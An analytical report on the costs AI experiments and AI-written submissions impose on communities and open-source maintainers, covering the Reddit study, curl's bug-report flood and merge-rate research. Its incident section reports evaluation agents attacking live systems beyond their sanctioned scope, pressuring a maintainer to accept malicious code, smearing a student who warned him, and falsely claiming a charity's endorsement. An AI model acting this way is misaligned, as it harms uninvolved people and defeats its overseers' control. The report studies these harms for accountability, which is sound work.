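Within days, the researchers issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology", announced that they would not publish, and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The university stressed that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish. It also said its ethics committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments began.

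The university then told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students had been working on it at the time. This seems inconsistent with the formal warning, since a university does not normally discipline someone for a project that none of its people carried out. Both could be true if the officially listed principal investigator was not the person who ran the experiment, but the university would not identify anyone.

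### Sanctions and new procedures since then

The formal warning is the only sanction against a researcher on the public record. The university promised an internal inquiry but does not seem to have published a report. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she first had to establish whether the university or private individuals were responsible. Her office does not appear to have published any findings since, and it is unclear whether Reddit pursued its legal demands further.

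The September 2025 guidance is the best available evidence of how the committee now works. It requires participants to agree in writing before a study begins. In an online study, clicking on a statement counts as consent, but simply continuing does not. Researchers who deceive people must explain the deception as soon as data collection ends, and those who collect data covertly must afterwards get each person's written consent to use it. Under this guidance, the Reddit team would have had to contact every poster individually and discard the data of anyone who didn't agree.

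But the guidance contains nothing about online communities, moderators or platform rules. If the committee has acted on its promise to coordinate with communities, it has done so outside this guidance. Some of the rules on deception may also predate the affair, so they should not be counted as reforms.

### Which harms were documented and which were feared?

Some of the harm is beyond dispute. The researchers deceived the people who wrote roughly a thousand posts, including 583 posts that they later dropped from the analysis. If the random assignment came out evenly, they also had a model profile the likely ethnicity and politics of the poster for about a third of the posts. The profiles drew on public comments, but people had not written those comments for that purpose.

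The experiment also distressed at least some members. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that it left him feeling violated. He had joined the forum after leaving most other social media, and valued it as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". He still thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the dangers of AI. According to Retraction Watch, the moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, some of them about trust.

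Hurst pointed out that a participant could have felt humiliated, or that something the AI wrote could have triggered a bad memory. A reader who had survived abuse might also reasonably be upset to learn that a fellow survivor was a program. No published account identifies anyone who suffered lasting psychological harm, but nobody appears to have followed up with the people who received the comments. The university's judgement that the risks were minimal also lacked such evidence.

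The experiment may also have done lasting damage to the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. No one seems to have measured whether participation or trust fell afterwards.

The moderators also feared that publishing the results would encourage more experiments of the same kind. The researchers did not publish, but their headline figure spread anyway. In August 2025, Horizons was still reporting as fact that the AI had been three to six times more successful than humans.

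## What does an unrequested submission cost the people who judge it?

A person with a language model can produce a bug report in minutes, but the recipient may need hours to find out whether it is true. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over networks, have documented this imbalance better than most. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, including in phones, cars and games consoles.

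In May 2025 somebody reported a flaw in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging session. Stenberg spent "far too much time" on it, he told FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. According to Brockmeier's (2026) account of the talk in *Open source security in spite of AI*, finding something to report used to take real effort, which kept the number of reports down. Now people can ask a chatbot for a flaw, ask it to make the flaw sound horrible, and send the result. Nothing suggests that the sender of the HTTP/3 report was testing an AI system, but a test would have taken just as much of Stenberg's time.

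### How long one report takes

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the time curl's security team spent on each report. In July 2025 the team had seven members, and three or four of them worked on each report. Each person spent perhaps 30 minutes on it, and sometimes one to three hours, so a single report took between one and a half and twelve hours of expert time. Stenberg was exasperated and estimated these times rather than logging them, but no better public figure seems to exist.

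Losing the same number of hours affects some people more than others. Stenberg works on curl full time, so he can lose three hours and still get other things done. He wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, and one bad report could use up all that time. The team had received eight such reports in the week before he wrote.

### A test of 200 bug reports

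A simple formula gives the cost of a test to the venue that receives it:

net cost to the venue = n(k·t·w − p·b)

Here n is the number of submissions, k the number of people who review each one, t the hours each reviewer spends on it, and w the value of an hour. The share of submissions that are useful is p, and each useful one is worth b to the venue. Reviewers spend time on every submission, but the venue benefits only from the useful ones.

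Suppose an evaluator sends curl 200 AI-written bug reports to see how many the team confirms.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| n, reports | 200 | Assumption |
| k, reviewers per report | 3.5 | Sourced: Stenberg's "3-4 persons" |
| t, hours per reviewer | 1 | Assumption, within Stenberg's range of half an hour to three hours |
| w, value of an hour | $100 | Assumption |
| p, useful share | 5% | Sourced: curl's confirmed rate in the first half of 2025 |
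| b, value of a useful report | $1,100 | curl's average reward (sourced), taken as equal to the benefit (assumption) |

The last figure comes from Stenberg, who wrote that the project had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine security problems since 2019.

Reviewing the 200 reports would take 700 hours, worth $70,000. Ten of them would be useful and bring in $11,000, so the project would end up $59,000 worse off. It breaks even when p equals k·t·w divided by b, which here is $350 divided by $1,100, or about 32%. The evaluator's system would need to be right 64 times out of 200. The answer changes a great deal with the time each reviewer spends:

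| Hours per reviewer | Cost of reviewing | Net cost at 5% useful | Net cost at 15% useful | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $35,000 | $24,000 | $2,000 | 16% |
| 1 | $70,000 | $59,000 | $37,000 | 32% |
| 3 | $210,000 | $199,000 | $177,000 | 95% |

The dollar amounts depend on the assumed rate of $100 an hour, and halving that rate would halve the break-even share. The hours are more reliable. Volunteers' hours count even though nobody pays for them, because the volunteers would have spent them on something else, such as fixing a bug that users had run into.

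The value of a useful report is also debatable. If 5% of reports were useful, the test would break even if each useful report were worth $7,000, which is quite plausible for software this widely used. But most of that value would go to curl's users, while the security team did the work. A test can therefore benefit the world and still leave the venue worse off. If the evaluator also collects a reward for each confirmed flaw, the rewards reduce the benefit to whoever funds them.

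The formula gives the two-hundredth report the same weight as the first, so it understates the burden of large tests. In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, so 200 would have been nearly two years' worth. If they arrived together, genuine reports from other people would wait behind them.

An evaluator could avoid this by sending one report to each of 200 projects. Brockmeier reports Stenberg's remark that the median project has a single maintainer, so k would fall to 1 and the total to 200 hours. But the lost time would be much harder to see, because each of the 200 strangers would lose an hour and have little reason to complain.

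### What happened to curl's reports

Stenberg estimates that one in six security reports to curl used to be genuine. By early July 2025, the team had found only about 5% of that year's reports to be genuine. He classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports made by AI. The other three quarters were neither genuine nor obviously made by AI, although he suspected AI in many of them.

In slides from after the bounty closed, Stenberg put the AI-written share at "30-70% of submissions" and noted that the exact rate is hard to assess. The confirmed rate is more reliable, because the team investigates whether a report is real but can only guess whether AI wrote it.

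Stenberg blamed money for much of the problem. curl's bug bounty offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and people labelled every report critical. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He publicly shamed others, which helped only somewhat. By the time of his FOSDEM talk, only one in every 20 to 30 reports was real, and curl had ended the bounty around the start of February 2026.

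The project took reports through GitHub for about a month, found that this worked badly, and returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the rewards. The reports then changed, and Stenberg (2026) declared in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was "not a problem anymore". According to a summary of the same post, the team was confirming about 15 to 16% of reports, and nearly all reports showed signs of AI. The number of reports had also doubled again.

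curl stopped paying bounties and changed platforms twice within a few weeks, while AI tools were improving, so its figures can't show how much each change mattered. On 4 February Stenberg said early data suggested that stopping the rewards "may not make much difference". A FOSDEM audience member whose project had never paid a bounty had seen such reports increase by 600%.

By June the curl project was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* on 5 June 2026 that it had 13 confirmed flaws waiting for publication with the next release, more than for any release before. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the team would handle no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, and that the security email address would be "a dead end" too.

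### Why better reports still cost time

The closure came after the quality of the reports had recovered. Applying the formula to curl's figures helps to explain why. The table below uses the confirmed rate from April and the volume from June, with the same assumptions of one hour per reviewer and $100 an hour.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed | 5% | 15% |
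| Unconfirmed reports per week | 1.9 | 6 |
| Hours of review per week | 7 | 24.5 |
| Hours of review per genuine flaw | 70 | 23 |
| Net cost per week | $590 | $1,300 |

The reports had become much more worthwhile by the usual standard, since the team spent a third as many hours finding each genuine flaw. But the weekly load had more than tripled, and so had the number of reports that came to nothing. The comparison probably exaggerates the change a little, because the second half of 2025 was busier than the first. Stenberg later put the 2026 rate at double the rate for all of 2025.

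Some of those unconfirmed reports had value. In the week that Stenberg described in *Daniel's week* on 11 April 2026, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Reports in this period often turned out to be about ordinary bugs, and several were about unclear documentation. These problems are worth fixing even though they are not security holes, but the formula leaves out the value of reporting them.

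It also leaves out the work that follows a true report. A false report needs no more work once somebody has refuted it, but when a report is true, the team has to assess how serious the flaw is, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and prepare a public advisory, all while corresponding with the person who found it. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on these tasks, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

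If we assume that each confirmed flaw takes one person another six hours, then at $100 an hour the benefit of a useful report falls from $1,100 to $500, and the break-even share rises from 32% to 70%. The change would be smaller or disappear if the reward already allowed for the extra work. A working patch from the reporter would save some of that work, but Stenberg says very few reporters supply one.

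An evaluator can't assume that testing a stronger model helps the venue. Stronger models reduce the work each finding takes, but the venue's total work also depends on how many reports arrive, and the evaluator decides how many to send. Strong models also don't always identify which of their findings matter. curl's team spent "a number of hours" reviewing five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from an arranged scan by Anthropic's Mythos, and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity.

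### Duplicate reports and longer reviews

A correct report can still be useless because somebody else has already sent it. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. He called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Evaluators are especially likely to send duplicates. If several companies test similar models on the same well-known project, each may count the same bug as a success, but the project benefits only from the first report.

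The delay also affects people outside the project. Help Net Security quotes Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, who says that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and that he can't see himself continuing to send original research to some programmes. GitHub's bounty team has kept its programme open but now requires a working demonstration of the flaw and its effect, which moves some of the checking back to the sender.

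Code changes put a similar load on reviewers, though researchers have measured it in different units. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and others, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If every round took equally long, t would rise by the same percentage, and the break-even share in the example would rise from 32% to about 36%. That is a modest increase, and rounds are an imperfect measure of time because one may be a quick question and another an afternoon's reading.

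The average also leaves out the pull requests that nobody reviews. Rahman and colleagues cite work finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. A maintainer who ignores a request spends almost no time on it. In another dataset they cite, 3,177 pull requests from AI agents drew 19,450 comments on particular lines of code, or about six each. The burden seems to fall unevenly, with some requests taking no time and others turning into long exchanges.

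In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, published in October 2026, respondents estimated that about a quarter of pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. On projects with more than 50 contributors the estimate was close to a third, and burnout had overtaken code quality as the main worry about AI-assisted work. The big projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they might be expected to spread the work over more reviewers.

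The survey is good evidence of how maintainers feel but weaker evidence of what they receive, because respondents gave estimates and the category combines AI-written submissions with poor ones. It includes both an excellent patch written with AI and a hopeless one written by hand.

### What the venues get in return

Stenberg also provides some of the best evidence for the benefits. At FOSDEM he said that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that every other method had missed. By May 2026 he estimated that they had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. The project had chosen to work with these tools, so the fixes are better evidence of what AI can find when a team wants the help than of the value of unrequested reports. But by April strangers with AI tools were also sending what he called "really good security reports", and a project that rejected all such reports would leave real vulnerabilities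 unfixed.

Other maintainers seem to agree about the quality. When Stenberg asked in a poll whether they were also getting more reports of decent quality, more than twenty projects said they were. He called the poll "totally unscientific", and he still saw a risk of overload.

AI may also make reviewing faster. Three quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help check submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. People who use AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%. That saving would lower the break-even share in the example from 32% to about 19%. Respondents also said AI halved the time they spent writing code. If contributors used the time saved to send twice as many changes, reviewers would still have about a fifth more work than before. These estimates are self-reported, and about one developer in five said AI slowed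 them down on the most complex tasks.

### How much of the load comes from tests?

Evaluations are probably a small share of unrequested submissions, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. curl's figures and the Linux Foundation survey sort submissions by quality or by whether AI was involved, not by why somebody sent them. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says most contributors act in good faith, to help a project, learn or advance their careers. It adds that even well-intentioned submissions can overwhelm maintainers when they grow faster than the capacity to review them, and that noisy contributions are older than AI.

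Tests whose size is public range from Sakana AI's three papers and Repairnator's 12 patches to XBOW's 1,000 or more security reports. At curl's pace of 3.5 hours per report, reviewing 1,000 of XBOW's reports would have taken 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, although companies with paid triagers may well be quicker. Evaluators could supply much of the information needed to estimate total review time, because they know how many submissions they sent and where.

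Even an accurate total wouldn't settle whether a particular test was too large, because that also depends on how much time the reviewers have. A company with its own security department might barely notice two hundred reports, but a volunteer with three hours a week for curl would need more than four years to work through the 700 hours alone.

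## What other damage can a test do to a community?

A test can harm a community even if it takes very little time to review. If a project accepts a bad submission, its software's users are put at risk. Members may also lose trust in one another, and maintainers who are tired of unwanted submissions may start turning newcomers away.

### Risk to the people who use the software

A harmful change that a project merges can reach everyone who installs the next version or uses programs built on that project. In the kernel study, Wu and Lu relied on themselves to warn the maintainers in time, but an evaluator can't do that without knowing that the submission exists.

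The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was in this position in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. In 10 of the 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in about one in five of its 43 runs.

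In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and pressed the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a bystander, Texas student Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent then tried to discredit him.

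AISI's finding of no harm seems to refer mainly to the damage the attempted attacks could have caused. The maintainer still had to fend off a manipulative stranger, and Demir was attacked for being right. On 26 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered its model's behaviour severe.

### Who is responsible for contact that nobody intended?

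Nobody at AISI meant to test the maintainer. The evaluators could not have asked for consent because they didn't know an agent would contact anyone. This makes the incident quite different from a covert test such as the kernel study.

But AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking, and not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its intended limits, although agents also went beyond those limits in runs where they had what they needed. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models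 improved.

AISI only had to foresee that a capable hacking agent with an open connection might attack something real, and limiting the connection would have guarded against that. It would be unreasonable to expect AISI to predict which project an agent would approach.

AI Village is a public experiment, run by a non-profit called Sage, in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts work towards goals that the organisers set. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in November 2025, describes how the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. After one charity, Heifer International, turned down a tool that the agents were promoting, the agents told other organisations that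 Heifer had endorsed it.

A month later, the organisers asked the agents to perform "random acts of kindness" for a variety of people. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The organisers did not choose the recipients, but they had effectively asked the agents to contact people. According to the same page, the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, but a language model wrote that account, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate.

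One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, on Christmas Day. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop."

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the email to Pike through AI Village's logs. He objected to wasting the time of people uninvolved in the experiment, and argued that only a human should decide to contact a stranger. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the time wasted was probably "pretty minimal", but that the organisers should have told the agents to stop sooner, when they began emailing organisations.

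Pike was angry that AI's backers, whom he blamed for damaging the planet and society, were having their machines thank him. Binksmith was probably right about the time, since a thank-you email takes seconds to read, so measuring the harm in reviewing hours would put it at almost nothing.

Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that Pike helped design a program that posted on a live internet forum more than four decades ago and fooled many readers. That may make his outrage less consistent, but it doesn't oblige van Rossum or anyone else to put up with such messages.

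### What does an evaluator owe the people it reached?

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties. AISI published its account on 4 August, began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour, and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The published account contains no apology, although AISI may have apologised privately.

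This is a good start, and notifying people individually is the most important part. Like Scott Shambaugh, a recipient can't tell whether a strange message came from a criminal, a prankster or a test. The evaluator has the records, so it should tell people what happened and which messages or files to distrust, even if it wasn't at fault.

The evaluator should also correct false statements that its agent made about other people. In Demir's case, it would confirm publicly that his warning was right. In Heifer's case, it would write to the organisations that received the invented endorsement. The evaluator should also offer to pay anyone who spent hours checking their systems because of the test.

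Who is at fault matters more for preventing damage. On 26 December, AI Village's organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. The agents started preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, so the organisers banned GitHub pull requests and comments too. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, June 2026) describes a stricter system in which agents must get approval for both the recipient and the message. The organisers approve a request only if it offers "substantial value to the human recipient".

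That is a sensible test, but the system relies on the agents following instructions. Willison had noted that an agent with free use of a computer could register another email account. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, as well as technical limits on internet access. An evaluator testing agents that may ignore instructions needs such controls too.

### Loss of trust among members

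Open-source projects depend on experienced members giving strangers a chance. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined community members' posts about AI contributions on blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for mentors. Several mentors described losing more than time. A beginner's mistakes used to show what the beginner had misunderstood, so a mentor could help. One mentor who had enjoyed reviewing flawed first attempts now felt they were doing "free work for robots to validate their code", and another asked whether they were supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini.

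Most of the contributions they complained about were presumably not tests, but a covert test can damage trust in the same way. Reviewers write feedback for a learner who doesn't exist, as some project owners did for Luc Esape. When they find out, they have a reason to be less generous to the next stranger. The quotations show how trust can be lost but not how often, because people upset about AI contributions are more likely to write about them.

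In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) studied how maintainers act on their suspicions by searching 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests labelled or retitled as slop. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, which merged only 11 of them. About 14% of the pull requests' authors had disclosed their use of AI from the start.

Many of the maintainers' reasons were concrete, such as a failed build or a duplicate request. In 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Raskin and colleagues' breakdown lists 439 requests that received no explanation, about a quarter of the total, although they write that most received none. Two projects, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, account for 339 of the 439, so closing requests without explanation may be less common elsewhere.

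The study can't establish how many of these pull requests AI wrote. Only 4.1% of the contributors protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as some reassurance that maintainers were not mislabelling beginners' own work. I find this weak reassurance, because a beginner whose first attempt gets called slop may leave without protesting.

### Worse treatment of newcomers

Maintainers also flagged 82 pull requests because of the author's profile, and in one project a bot flagged authors for reasons that included having a new account. This may help catch spam, but beginners often have new accounts too.

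Afroz and colleagues tried to measure the wider effect in 294 widely used projects. They used weekly data from 2023 and 2024 to estimate what would have happened in 2025 if earlier patterns had continued. This estimate is the counterfactual, and they compared it with what actually happened:

| Difference from the counterfactual in 2025 | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|
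| Pull requests per week, all projects combined | 497 more | 25 more |
| Pull requests, relative change | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Merge rate, relative change | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Merge rate, percentage points | −3 | −9 |

The 18.18% fall is relative. The two merge-rate figures imply that projects would have merged about half of the one-time contributors' pull requests but actually merged about 41%.

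Extra submissions can't explain most of this fall. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more pull requests a week across all 294 projects. Even if maintainers had rejected all of these, the merge rate would have dropped by only about three percentage points. The rest of the fall must have come from a change in what people submitted or in how projects handled it. The study can't separate the two, so it doesn't show whether maintainers were treating outsiders worse.

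Afroz and colleagues also cannot show that AI caused the fall, because they had no comparison group of projects untouched by AI and did not observe which contributors used it. They acknowledge that other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth, could have contributed. When they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in January 2024, they found no significant effect on pull requests overall. That is encouraging, but they did not run this check separately for one-time contributors.

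One-time contributors are not quite the same as newcomers, because they include experienced programmers who fix a single bug and move on, but not beginners who come back. A better test of whether maintainers had become harsher would have reviewers judge first contributions from 2023 and 2025 without knowing the year.

The cause is similarly unclear in Raskin and colleagues' data. The number of flagged pull requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026, but part of the rise may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Their search also misses projects that close such requests without using the word, so the 76 projects it found are a minimum. Raskin and colleagues still think the problem is less evenly spread than the most affected maintainers might believe, whereas Afroz and colleagues call it an ecosystem-wide crisis.

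There is more direct evidence that some projects are becoming less open. One mentor told the mailing list that their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years, and another said theirs had stopped assigning issues. Afroz and colleagues also surveyed 229 open-source practitioners about possible responses. While 71% said they would be likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them, only 34% favoured bringing more people into triage. Afroz and colleagues worry that the easiest defences will keep out beginners who might have become maintainers, a problem that would take years to show.

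Neither study separates tests from other AI contributions, so the fall in merge rates does not measure how much damage evaluators do. The clearest case of a test making a project less open is still the kernel developers' 2021 ban on the University of Minnesota, which also shut out people there who had nothing to do with the experiment.

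## How much does a real acceptance decision tell an evaluator?

A test that takes maintainers' time and risks their goodwill could still be worthwhile if their decisions showed how good an AI system's work was. Researchers have studied merges more closely than payments or replies because GitHub keeps a public record of them. Most of the studies below use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. None of its pull requests is later than October 2025, so the rates below are for older agents than today's. Because these studies share a dataset, they also can't independently confirm one another.

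### What the headline merge rates count

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened on fairly popular projects. The projects merged 71.48% of them. OpenAI's Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests and had 82.59% of its own merged. Without Codex, the overall merge rate falls to about 51%. GitHub's Copilot had the lowest rate, 43.04%.

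Codex may not have written better code than Copilot. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, explain that developers using Codex review the result before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot works on issues developers assign to it. Many of Codex's bad attempts may therefore never have become pull requests.

The rate for a single agent also depends on the sample. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a merge rate of 59% in Ehsani and colleagues' data, but *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code requests. One reason is that Watanabe and colleagues left out requests that were still open. In the sample of bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026), leaving out open requests raises Claude Code's rate from 57% to 73%.

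Watanabe and colleagues also kept only requests from contributors who had sent the same project enough human-written ones for a comparison. This favours insiders, and projects merged 91.0% of these contributors' human-written requests. Of the merged Claude Code requests, 54.9% went in without changes, which is about 46% of all 567 submitted.

### The submitter's standing

The person who merges an agent's work is often the person who asked for it. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,262 performance fixes and reports that, of the merged fixes from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person operating the agent merged between 81% and 95%. For example, the owner of the audio project wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to store some data so the program wouldn't have to recompute it, but the new code never stored it.

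Such a merge is weak evidence of real-world performance because nobody independent has judged the work. An evaluator who writes to strangers is in a very different position, closer to that of an account with no recorded connection to the project. Projects accepted only 3 of 48 fixes from such accounts, compared with 77% of those from an owner's account and 51% of those from earlier contributors. This group is small and mostly bot accounts, so the exact rate could easily be different elsewhere.

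Acceptance also varies with a project's history with agents. Projects that had merged over 90% of their earlier agent requests accepted 84% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged 40% or fewer accepted 33%.

Projects that invited agents inflate the headline acceptance rates because their maintainers chose the tool, often chose the task, and expect the result. Maintainers who like the agent's work also keep giving it more, so their projects supply more of the data than projects that tried it once and gave up. The 71% rate is therefore a bad forecast of how strangers would respond to unrequested work.

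A contributor's standing in a project also complicates comparisons between agents and humans. *Merged, Not Measured* compared 1,059 agent requests, almost all from the agent Devin, with 953 human requests in the same five projects. The projects merged 41% of the agent requests and 80% of the human ones, but many of the humans could merge their own work. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

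In one of the five projects, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines of code, received no approval and closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got another contributor's approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that. The code was the same, so the outcomes must have differed for another reason, possibly that Devin was visibly a bot.

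### What rejections reveal

Peralta and colleagues traced 35.7% of a sample of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, such as a duplicate or a request that somebody had opened only as a test. The other 33.1% had no visible reason. Agent failures could therefore account for anywhere from about 36% of the rejections, if bad work caused none of the unexplained ones, to about 69%, if it caused all of them.

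Other samples contain many rejections that reveal little about the code. Ehsani and colleagues found that 38% of 600 rejected pull requests had received no meaningful human review and 23% duplicated other work. Alam and colleagues found that another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1% of 326 unmerged bug fixes. A duplicate may be good code that arrived too late. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 23 failures that came from the agent's supplier, including one in which Copilot had used up its allowance of requests.

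Project priorities also affect the result. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance changes. An evaluator could raise an agent's merge rate considerably just by sending more documentation changes.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback in 67.9% of the rejections it sampled. A rejection without an explanation may still be right. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 23 rejected fixes that claimed a measured improvement, and only six of the claims held up, while 13 failed completely. But for 16 of the 23, an AI agent had to make up the test workload, so some of the fixes might have done better in normal use.

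### Merges with little or no review

A merge doesn't always mean that a person examined the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests from AI agents have no recorded human review. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 28.3% of agent pull requests almost immediately. Even a comment from a maintainer's account may not come from a person. In crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents had written the review.

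In other cases, reviewers did some of the work. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merges needed reviewer feedback or extra commits from a reviewer, usually to add tests or meet the project's conventions. This happened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merges and one of Codex's 167. A merge rate counts every merge as the agent's success, although most of Copilot's show what the agent and a reviewer could do together.

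Merges still carry some information about the code. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a test in which Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, compared 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same agent and project. The model wasn't told which fix the project had merged, but it preferred the merged one in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or added less complexity. The result may overstate how informative merges are, because some of the fixes had probably improved during review and the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data.

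### How two different agents can get the same score

Acceptance rates depend on the quality of the work and on two kinds of error by the people judging it:

a = q·s + (1−q)·f

Here a is the acceptance rate, which the evaluator observes, and q is the share of submissions that are good, which the evaluator wants to know. The chance of acceptance is s for good work and f for bad work. "Good" means whatever the evaluator wants to measure, such as correct and maintainable code.

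Suppose agent A sends 100 fixes to maintainers who have never heard of it, and agent B sends 100 to maintainers who invited it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Agent A, unknown | Agent B, invited |
|---|---|---|
| Good fixes | 80 | 50 |
| Chance that a good fix is accepted (s) | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that a bad fix is accepted (f) | 10% | 20% |
| Good fixes accepted | 48 | 40 |
| Bad fixes accepted | 2 | 10 |
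| Acceptance rate (a) | 50% | 50% |

Both agents score 50%, although A's work is much better. Rearranging the formula gives q = (a − f)/(s − f), but an evaluator rarely knows s or f. Neither is likely to be perfect, since maintainers accepted only 68% of even human-written patches when they re-reviewed them for METR. If s and f were equal, the acceptance rate would contain no information about quality.

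A fairer test would randomly assign each project in a single pool to one of the two agents. Then s and f would be about the same for both agents, and the difference in their acceptance rates would be the difference in quality multiplied by (s − f). With A's values, a 20-point difference in quality would become a 10-point difference in acceptance.

The evaluator then needs more submissions to detect the difference. If 80% of one agent's work is good and 60% of another's is, an evaluator using the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 80 submissions from each agent when the judges never make mistakes. With A's error rates, the evaluator needs about 385 from each, so maintainers would have to review nearly five times as many.

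### Does merged code hold up?

Later events can expose mistakes that reviewers missed. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that when 30 merged fixes were re-run, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the original tests didn't cover. The sample was limited to fixes that were practical to run in isolation, so these proportions may not apply to merges in general.

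Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later fix for a problem the merge had introduced. Within the same projects and period, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones, though the absolute difference was small (3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans). An AI judge classified most of the cases, and a human check confirmed about 90% of the fixes it identified.

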